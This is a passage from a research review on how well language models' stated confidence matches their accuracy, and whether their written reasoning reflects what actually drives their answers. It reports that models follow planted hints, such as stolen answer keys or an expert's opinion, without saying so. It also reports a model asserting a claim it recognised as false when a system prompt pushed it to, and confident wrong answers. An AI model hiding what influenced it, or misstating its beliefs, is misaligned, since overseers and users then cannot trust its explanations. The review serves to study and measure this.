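Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models. But their guesses were hardly more accurate. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the 11 models reached between 53% and 55%. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed almost equally well, but Haiku's stated confidence averaged 80% and Gemini's averaged 53%.

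Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell as much as the chance of success did, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changed. The slope averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, which gave nearly the same confidence whether the margin was one year or 20.

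Some models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. An automated judge found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. It found almost no such use in answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but their calibration errors of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than any chat model's. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain all of the reasoning models' advantage over chat models. The comparison can't show that reasoning causes the advantage, because the two groups also differ in size, age and training.

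LifeEval also tests only uncertainty about how long strangers live, which a model can estimate from general knowledge. Good calibration there doesn't show that a model can judge whether its own knowledge is sound, which is what a user with a medical or legal question mostly needs to know. Claude Sonnet 4 had a calibration error of 0.063 on LifeEval, but 0.33 on the logic puzzles and 0.45 on HaluEval.

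### Newer models on private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on their own benchmark, ConfidenceBench, in July 2026. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that the answers can't leak into training data. Fifty are puzzles about physical objects, such as where a marble ends up when somebody turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty are calculations, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last fifty are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100.

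Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, where lower is better. Five models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875, but so did the perfectly calibrated one-level model in the previous section. A fairer comparison for each model is an imaginary one with the same accuracy that states that accuracy as its confidence on every question. The last column of the table gives the imaginary model's score, calculated from the published accuracy.

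| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Same accuracy, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
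| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five that did worse than random guessing, but its confidence figures still carried some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures did no better than a constant 69%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures were misleading. Nearly all were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the high ones were often wrong.

Of the two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets more of its score from correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 gets more from identifying which answers were doubtful. The human did best by this measure, but the human baseline is a single volunteer who had internet access and exactly one minute per question, so it can't show how models compare with people in general.

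Within a generation, the larger model of a family had the better Brier score, which fits what Xiong and colleagues found in 2023. Newer models were usually better too, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the clear exception. The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Standard effort seems to have helped compared with low effort, but high effort made no clear further difference, and scores varied by around 0.01 between runs. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which training for reasoning made models worse at declining questions that have no answer.

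Here too, not every model was overconfident, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence, the rate expected from blind guessing, but were right more often than that. Presumably some kiosk colours are more common than others, and a model can use this to guess without knowing the particular kiosk, so these questions aren't a pure test of whether a model recognises that it knows nothing about the answer.

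### Whether the newest models decline to answer

Most of the results at hand for the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 families are about a related skill, declining to answer instead of guessing. The main source is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a model scores best if it answers whenever it is more than 50% sure.

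In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. The rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. Scores have risen quickly since. One version of the leaderboard from autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, had GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. For the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads that version with 67.

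Much of this progress comes from knowing more. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. With a net score of 67, it must get about 12% wrong, which leaves about 9% that it declines or answers only in part. So when it lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. If each error cost nine points instead of one, as would suit a user who needs to be 90% sure, the same answers would score about −29, and a model that refused every question would beat it. (Fable 5.2 might decline more often if it were told about the penalty.)

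Artificial Analysis reports this second quantity separately as the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, 4%. They almost always decline to answer when they can't answer correctly, as a cautious user would want. But the rate doesn't measure how often a model answers correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third with 8%, and a program that refused every question would score 0%. The hallucination rate is therefore only informative alongside accuracy, and neither Gemini model is in the top three for accuracy or net score.

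Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, or 57 on the scale used above. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers, so the net score hardly changed. Users might prefer the newer model if they can easily check its answers, and the older one if they can't. Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but different safeguards, scored only 43 on the leaderboard. The 14-point difference must therefore come from test conditions, such as question selection, grading or the safeguards.

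For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversations are closer to ordinary use than a quiz is, but OpenAI warns that they are unusually difficult and don't reflect the normal error rate. Both companies' sections on hallucination count errors but don't compare stated confidence with accuracy. A model could improve on every measure in those sections and still use the same assured tone for its right and wrong answers.

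### Prompts and round numbers

A model's stated confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tell the model that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess, and they show a sample reply with a probability of 75. Michael and colleagues ask for brief reasoning on multiple-choice questions, then a probability for every option. Giving figures for the rejected answers may itself lower the model's confidence in the one it chose. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may partly reflect the prompt's framing, and they cite a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues in which prompt design substantially changed how well calibrated models were.

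The same model can look well calibrated in one test and poorly calibrated in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had calibration errors between 0.01 and 0.15 on the six question sets of Michael and colleagues, but 0.198 on ConfidenceBench. Both the questions and the prompts differ between the two tests, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the prompts' wording. Users also word their questions differently from both benchmarks.

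Companies that build products on a model usually give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. Anthropic tested whether system prompts could make its models contradict their own stated beliefs, and found that Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. With a suitable system prompt, it would write that the moon landing was faked, although it identified this claim as false in its reasoning trace. If a system prompt can change what a model asserts, it can probably also change how sure the model sounds, but the calibration tests above don't vary the system prompt.

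Models also tend to state confidence in round numbers. In LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' confidence figures were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models and fewer than 1% of token probabilities. Rounding to the nearest five does little harm by itself, because it moves a figure by at most 2.5 points, though Michael and colleagues regard it as a key flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 99% of its LifeEval figures and was better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rounded 49%. Rounding matters most near the top of the scale, where 95% means one error in 20 and 99% means one in 100.

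A more serious problem is that some models use very few confidence figures, all of them high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics questions from three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and confidence stayed high on wrong answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got only 57% right. Its AUROC was 0.554, barely better than chance. These are all small models, and the best models on ConfidenceBench used a much wider range of figures.

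### Long answers and unprompted hedging

Both calibration benchmarks attach confidence to a short answer, such as a letter, "true" or an age. Assistants more often write several paragraphs, where a single confidence figure is ambiguous. ffrench-Constant and colleagues say their results may not carry over to long answers, extended conversations or languages other than English. OpenAI's test with real conversations covers long replies, counting a reply as wrong if it contains any error, but it involves no confidence figures. A good score on ConfidenceBench is therefore weak evidence that "90% confident" at the end of a long medical explanation is accurate.

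The tests differ most from ordinary use in asking for a confidence level, which most users don't do. Most users see only the wording of the answer, such as "It's Fincher" or "I think it's Fincher, but I'm not certain". A model could give percentages that closely match its accuracy when asked, but otherwise state everything as plain fact.

The benchmarks are not designed to measure uncertainty that models express in words, and some discard or replace answers that contain it. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models gave 54 answers like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". The researchers found these replies promising but had no way to score them, so they left them out. ConfidenceBench treats a disclaimer without a clear choice as a refusal and replaces it with a random answer at 25% confidence. It does the same when a model declines to quote a book for copyright reasons, which has nothing to do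 with uncertainty.

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva compared how decisive each answer sounded with how consistently the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. The match was poor, and without special instructions the models mostly sounded decisive even when their repeated answers disagreed. The models tested are now old, and the result depends on how researchers estimate internal confidence, as the first section explained. Comparing the wording with whether the answer is right would avoid that problem, but researchers would first have to decide how often an answer should be right when it is stated flatly or begins with "I think".

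## Tests of whether stated reasons match what drives the answer

Researchers can check confidence figures against an answer key, but they can't look up why a model gave its answer, so they test its stated reasons indirectly. They change something in the question or in the model's written reasoning, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the model's explanation. In the medicine example, a researcher could ask about the two tablets again in neutral wording. If the answer changed from "yes" to "no", the hopeful wording had probably influenced the first answer, and an explanation that mentioned only the drugs' routes through the body left out that influence.

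These tests matter because many researchers already treat a reasoning trace as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning presented it as a way to understand how the model works. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues developed the best-known version of the test in 2023. They added cues that should not affect the answer to prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this result ruled out the simplest account of a reasoning trace, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

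Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. Whenever the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace acknowledged it. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

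Young then repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 academic questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the hint.

Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and its acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in the second, nearly double the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the grader used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the studies. A published rate therefore depends on the hints and the grading as well as the model.

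Changing only the grader can make a large difference to the measured rate. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, graded the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A keyword search counted 74.4% as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces without a keyword match raised this to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader instead produced the 69.7% reported above. The table compares the last two methods.

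| What the hint tells the model | Cases | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question mark this option as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
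| A stolen answer key gives this option | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The keyword method and Claude Sonnet 4 disagree most about the professor hint. In 883 cases, the keyword method counted the trace as acknowledging the hint and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened twice. The keyword method looks only for a mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on it. For example, a trace might note that a professor favours option B, work through the question at length and then choose B, without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

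Neither standard is obviously right, and the choice between them affects which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the keyword method but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. The two rankings still partly agreed, with a correlation of 0.67.

Claude Sonnet 4 found the lowest rates for the professor and the earlier conversation. Young suggests that models have learned to flag rule-breaking, such as using a stolen answer key, but not to disclose that they deferred to somebody. This is a problem for ordinary users, who seldom give a model illicit information but often mention what an expert told them or what the assistant said earlier.

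Some of the apparent omissions may not be omissions, because Young attributed every switch to the hinted option to the hint, and a model can also switch for unrelated reasons. A sixth kind of hint, which only moved the target option to first place, came before such a switch in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If models switch about that often without a hint, more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the table's first row could be switches unrelated to the hint, where the model had no influence to report.

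Users who see only the final reply are even less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning traces mentioned it in about 87.5% of cases and the replies in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a reply may have been too short to include reasons.

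### Deleting and altering reasoning steps

To test whether a model used the reasoning it wrote, researchers edit that reasoning and ask for the answer again. A hint test shows only whether the trace leaves something out.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a large Anthropic model's answers depended on its written reasoning, using eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. On algebra problems, the model's answer with the complete reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of easy science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time, so most of those answers were settled before the model wrote anything.

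In another experiment, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The original reasoning correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, found that this was not among the options, and chose 4.67% as the closest. It relied on the altered text even though the correct figure was still in the question.

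Two further experiments tested whether the reasoning text helps for some reason other than its meaning. Replacing the text with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording it left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words.

Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most of the tasks, probably because they could answer more questions without it. A low score in such a test may therefore mean only that the question was easy. Lanham and colleagues also caution that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still accurately explain it, and that a model may use its reasoning even if that reasoning is incomplete.

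Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran a finer version of this test on 16 newer models. To measure what they call necessity, they deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed. To measure sufficiency, they gave the model each sentence by itself and recorded how often it reached the same answer. Their overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), so reasoning scores highest if every sentence matters and none is enough alone.

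By this measure, much of the reasoning was "decorative". When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, deleting a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer 0.1% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 14.8% on the reviews and 4.8% on mathematics problems. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1 relied on their steps much more, at 91% and 93% on mathematics. These results are compatible with R1's failure to mention hints, because a model may need every step it writes and still leave out what led it to those steps.

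However, deleting single sentences is not enough to show that the reasoning is "decorative". If a trace gives two good reasons for calling a review negative, either might be enough, so deleting one may change nothing even if the model used both. Basu and Chakraborty's follow-up supports this reading. For Claude Opus, necessity was 35% on invented reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, and 3% on reviews with a single signal. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 28% and 8%.

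Some of the other figures are hard to interpret. OpenAI's o4-mini has the highest score in the study, partly because a single sentence led it back to its original verdict on a review only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would match the original about 50% of the time. Kimi-K2.5 judged only 3% of reviews correctly when told to answer without reasoning. The models may often have given no readable verdict, which the test then counted as a different or wrong one. Basu and Chakraborty reject that explanation for Kimi after trying three ways of asking for the answer, but Kimi scored 0% with all three, and bad judgment doesn't easily explain that score either.

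The doubt also applies to a category they call "scaffolding", in which writing out the reasoning improves accuracy but no particular step matters. Their main example is Kimi on mathematics, where accuracy was 2% without reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting a step changed the answer only about 1% of the time. If the 2% score was low partly because Kimi failed to produce readable answers, the benefit of reasoning is smaller than it looks.

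### Comparing influence with mention

A model could do well on hint tests by mentioning everything in the question, whether or not it mattered. Researchers can guard against this by measuring how strongly each factor influences the answers and checking whether explanations mention the influential factors more often than the others. If changing a patient's age alters the diagnosis in 40% of cases and changing the patient's sex alters it in 5%, faithful explanations should mention age far more often.

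*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tests that change one factor at a time. Siegel and colleagues inserted single words into questions, while Matton and colleagues changed whole concepts, such as a person's job. Their results differ on whether larger models explain themselves better. Siegel and colleagues found that they do, Matton and colleagues found the opposite, and a third group had mixed results.

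Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked models to decide whether two database records describe the same thing and to state the influence of each factor as a number. For example, an explanation for two camera listings might give the model number "D850" a weight of 0.8 and the words "Full-frame" a weight of 0.1. To test such weights, the researchers removed the highly rated features and measured how much the models' performance dropped.

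Across three models and ten datasets, the weights were often unstable when the prompt changed and only "weakly faithful". Programs that estimate influence by repeatedly altering the records and checking how the answers change were more reliable, but they need far more computation because each alteration requires another answer from the model.

### Whether an explanation helps predict the next answer

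Mayne and colleagues start from the premise that a good explanation should let an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. If a model says it expects an employee to quit because they joined recently, an observer should be able to predict its answer for a similar employee who joined years ago.

One test used 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Except in the dilemmas, paired cases differed in at most two features and came from real data or, for staff turnover, an existing synthetic dataset. The model under test answered the first case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, received both cases and the first answer, and predicted how the tested model would answer the second case, once without the explanation and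 once with it.

The score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 78%, they add 8 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 8/30, or about 27%. The same 8 points would give a score of 80% if accuracy rose from 90% to 98%. A score of 0 means explanations do not help on average, and a negative score means they make predictions worse.

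Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models in January 2026 and averaged the results over five predictors. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

| Model | Predictor accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG | "Highly misleading" explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
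| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no such trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest score, 36.5%. Longer reasoning made little difference. Even with the best explanations, the predictors got more than one case in six wrong.

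Any sensible argument for a model's first answer might make its second easier to guess, so a higher score need not mean that the explanation reveals anything about the model itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5).

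In one pair of cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently she had joined, while Claude's emphasized her low salary for her age and education. In the second case, which had a longer-serving employee with a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude again predicted that she would quit. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers in the second case when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

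This is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack. It also holds for the Gemma models, which don't write a reasoning trace that could give them an advantage. But the effect is small. For GPT-5, explanations from other model families scored 31.7% and its own scored 35.9%, so another model could have supplied most of the information these explanations contributed.

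Explanations added 11 to 12 points to the accuracy of the three weaker predictors, but only about 5 points to that of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Without an explanation, the predictors overestimated how often the answer would change between the two cases. Explanations partly corrected this error, and better predictors had less of it to correct. All the predictors were language models, so the scores don't directly measure how much explanations would help a human reader.

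### Misleading explanations and the traffic dilemma

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The label may overstate the harm, because it doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict either way.

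The clearest example is a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that an autonomous car should generally keep to its path and not intentionally hit pedestrians. The researchers then swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

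If the stated principle had determined the first answer, it should have determined the second the same way. But each model answered each version only once, so this single pair can't establish that sex was the true reason. A nearly undecided model might have switched by chance. That would still count against the explanation, since neither model described its choice as a close call.

Explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made the predictors considerably worse.

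Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models they tested mostly have trouble describing how they use task-relevant information. In the income data, changes to race, sex or age did not make highly misleading explanations more likely, but changes to education did. In the cancer data, changes to the radiotherapy feature were the most likely to produce such explanations. Some individual cases do fit the idea that models hide their biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. It then predicted the opposite for a black, divorced woman with the same job and education.

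Each model also rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Across all the models, 57% of high-confidence answers were correct, compared with 68% of the few low-confidence ones, so high confidence did not mean an answer was more likely to be right. But explanations were more useful when confidence was high, especially for commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations added 17 points to the predictors' accuracy when its confidence was high and 3 points when it was low. This may be because confidence partly reflects how clear-cut the model's own rule is, and a clear rule is easier to describe even if it is wrong.

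### Whether the omissions matter

Critics of hint tests argue that the omissions these tests find matter little. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, develops this objection with an experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It notes that a model can use a hint such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" without writing anything down. Its written reasoning may leave out the hint for the same reason that a person's working leaves out how they read the question. By contrast, a model would probably need to work through a plan for sabotage in writing.

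METR gave three models mathematics problems they had failed ten times out of ten and added one of 131 clues to each problem, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as a note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how well the models could solve each clue without writing any reasoning.

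In 21,272 runs with clues that models could use only by reasoning in writing, METR found only three in which a model may have both hidden its working and failed to mention the clue. Models often failed to mention the clues in Anthropic's original tests, which required no written reasoning. This suggests that models' written reasoning is much more complete for hard problems than tests like Anthropic's imply.

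The near-perfect result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A trace passes if it either mentions the clue or shows all the main steps for solving it. In METR's example, a model that solves the clue "7 + 8 * 2" step by step passes even if it writes that the sum came to it in a dream. Under the stricter definition, which requires the trace to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also had to push the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this pushing may have made the models mention the clues more.

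Whether the relaxed definition is enough depends on who is reading. A safety team wants to know whether a model is doing something it shouldn't, and the dream story would give it away. METR built an automatic detector that read only the problem and the model's output, and it caught 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, including 99% of those with the simplest clues. It also raised a false alarm on 3.8% of the honest runs. (If only one run in 100 used a clue, about four out of five alarms would be false.)

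The influences that most often concern users who ask why an assistant gave its answer, such as a leading question, an expert's opinion or a patient's race, are simple enough to affect an answer without any written reasoning. METR's result therefore offers no assurance about them, and METR itself warns against taking traces at face value.

Mayne and colleagues raise a different problem with hint tests. The tests work only when a hint changes the answer, and hints change newer models' answers less often. The results therefore describe a shrinking and increasingly unusual part of a model's behaviour. Ordinary changes to a case, such as a different patient age, should keep affecting a model's answers however capable it becomes.

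### Whether such tests suit explanations at all

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests that alter the input can measure how faithful a model's explanations are. Researchers designed many of these tests for simpler systems that always give the same output for the same input. A language model may answer differently when it is run again or when a comma is missing. It may also ignore the altered text and answer from memory, or react to the unnatural wording instead of the intended change. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

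Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness by collecting repeated answers from some of the open models. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. They made similar estimates for the rest of the Qwen 3 family but not for the commercial models.

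With Qwen 3 32B, the score stayed between 26% and 30% across three versions of the prompt. The versions differed only in the role they gave the model, for example "physician" or "cardiologist", so this doesn't rule out sensitivity to smaller changes in wording.

Their use of existing records better addresses the worry about unnatural inputs. When they applied an earlier method that edits one concept at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Existing records avoid such contradictions but are available only for tasks that fit into a table. For questions about social stereotypes, the researchers had to use a language model to write the altered versions, and the scores fell to 9.4% and 2.9% for the two models they tested.

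Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. The advantage of models' own explanations over those from other families counts against the strongest form of this claim, though an advantage of two to four points leaves most of it standing. (Evidence from inside the models, which the next section covers, bears on it more directly.)

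Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people make good decisions, treating them as arguments to evaluate rather than as reports of what drove the answer. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires measuring faithfulness.

Developers have not agreed on how to test whether a model's stated reasons match what drives its answers. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer had reported a comprehensive set of these faithfulness tests as of November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind covers the subject in research papers but does not report it systematically in its frontier safety reports. The review suggests Mayne and colleagues' approach as a possible way to compare models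 from different companies.

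## What the inside of a model shows about its confidence and reasons

Researchers with access to a model's internals can record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see whether its stated confidence or explanation changes too. This tests whether the model's statements about itself describe anything that happened inside it, and does so more directly than studying its behaviour alone. Most of the evidence comes from small open models giving short answers, because few outsiders can inspect commercial models this way.

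### Reading and changing activations

An LLM processes text in a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62. For each token, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A mechanism called attention lets each token's activations depend on those of earlier tokens, but not later ones.

A list of activations defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many properties, such as a model's confidence, seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space. Researchers use several methods to find these directions and test their effects.

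| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts some property | The activations contain the information, but the model may not use it |
| Steering | Add a direction to the activations | The direction can change the output |
| Patching | Damage the input, then restore the original activations in one place | That place holds enough information to bring back some of the output |
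| Noising | Replace the activations in one place with an average | The output normally depends on that place |
| Attention blocking | Stop one token from drawing on another | The model normally passes information between them |

A probe shows only a correlation. The other methods can show a cause, but a large change to the activations might simply disrupt the model, so researchers often repeat an intervention at a neighbouring token, where they expect no effect.

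### When a model works out its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, by Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares two accounts of where a model's stated confidence comes from. The "just-in-time" account is that the model assesses its answer only when asked how confident it is. The "cached retrieval" account is that the model assesses its answer while producing it, stores the result, and looks it up if asked.

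The order of the prompt makes it possible to tell whether a confidence signal arose before the model was asked for one. Gemma 3 27B received a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model then gave its choice. Activations at one token can't depend on later tokens, so any confidence signal at the line break must have arisen before the model processed the request.

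The researchers derived a confidence direction by comparing 25 answers Gemma had rated "Almost certain" with 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction reflected more than whether an answer was right. Adding the direction at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, as expected if the model stores a signal and retrieves it later. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

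In the patching experiment, researchers replaced the tokens of confident answers with averages, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at only the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Doing the same at the next token recovered none of it.

The researchers tested whether the line break stores information about confidence or only the answer, which the model would then assess when asked. They took the line-break activations that followed a low-confidence answer and transplanted them into the prompt for a high-confidence one. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers of similar confidence changed it much less, so the line break must hold information about confidence in particular.

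Attention-blocking experiments suggest that the signal passes from the answer to the line break and from there to the final colon. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than preventing it from attending to an irrelevant token. Preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed it in about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers.

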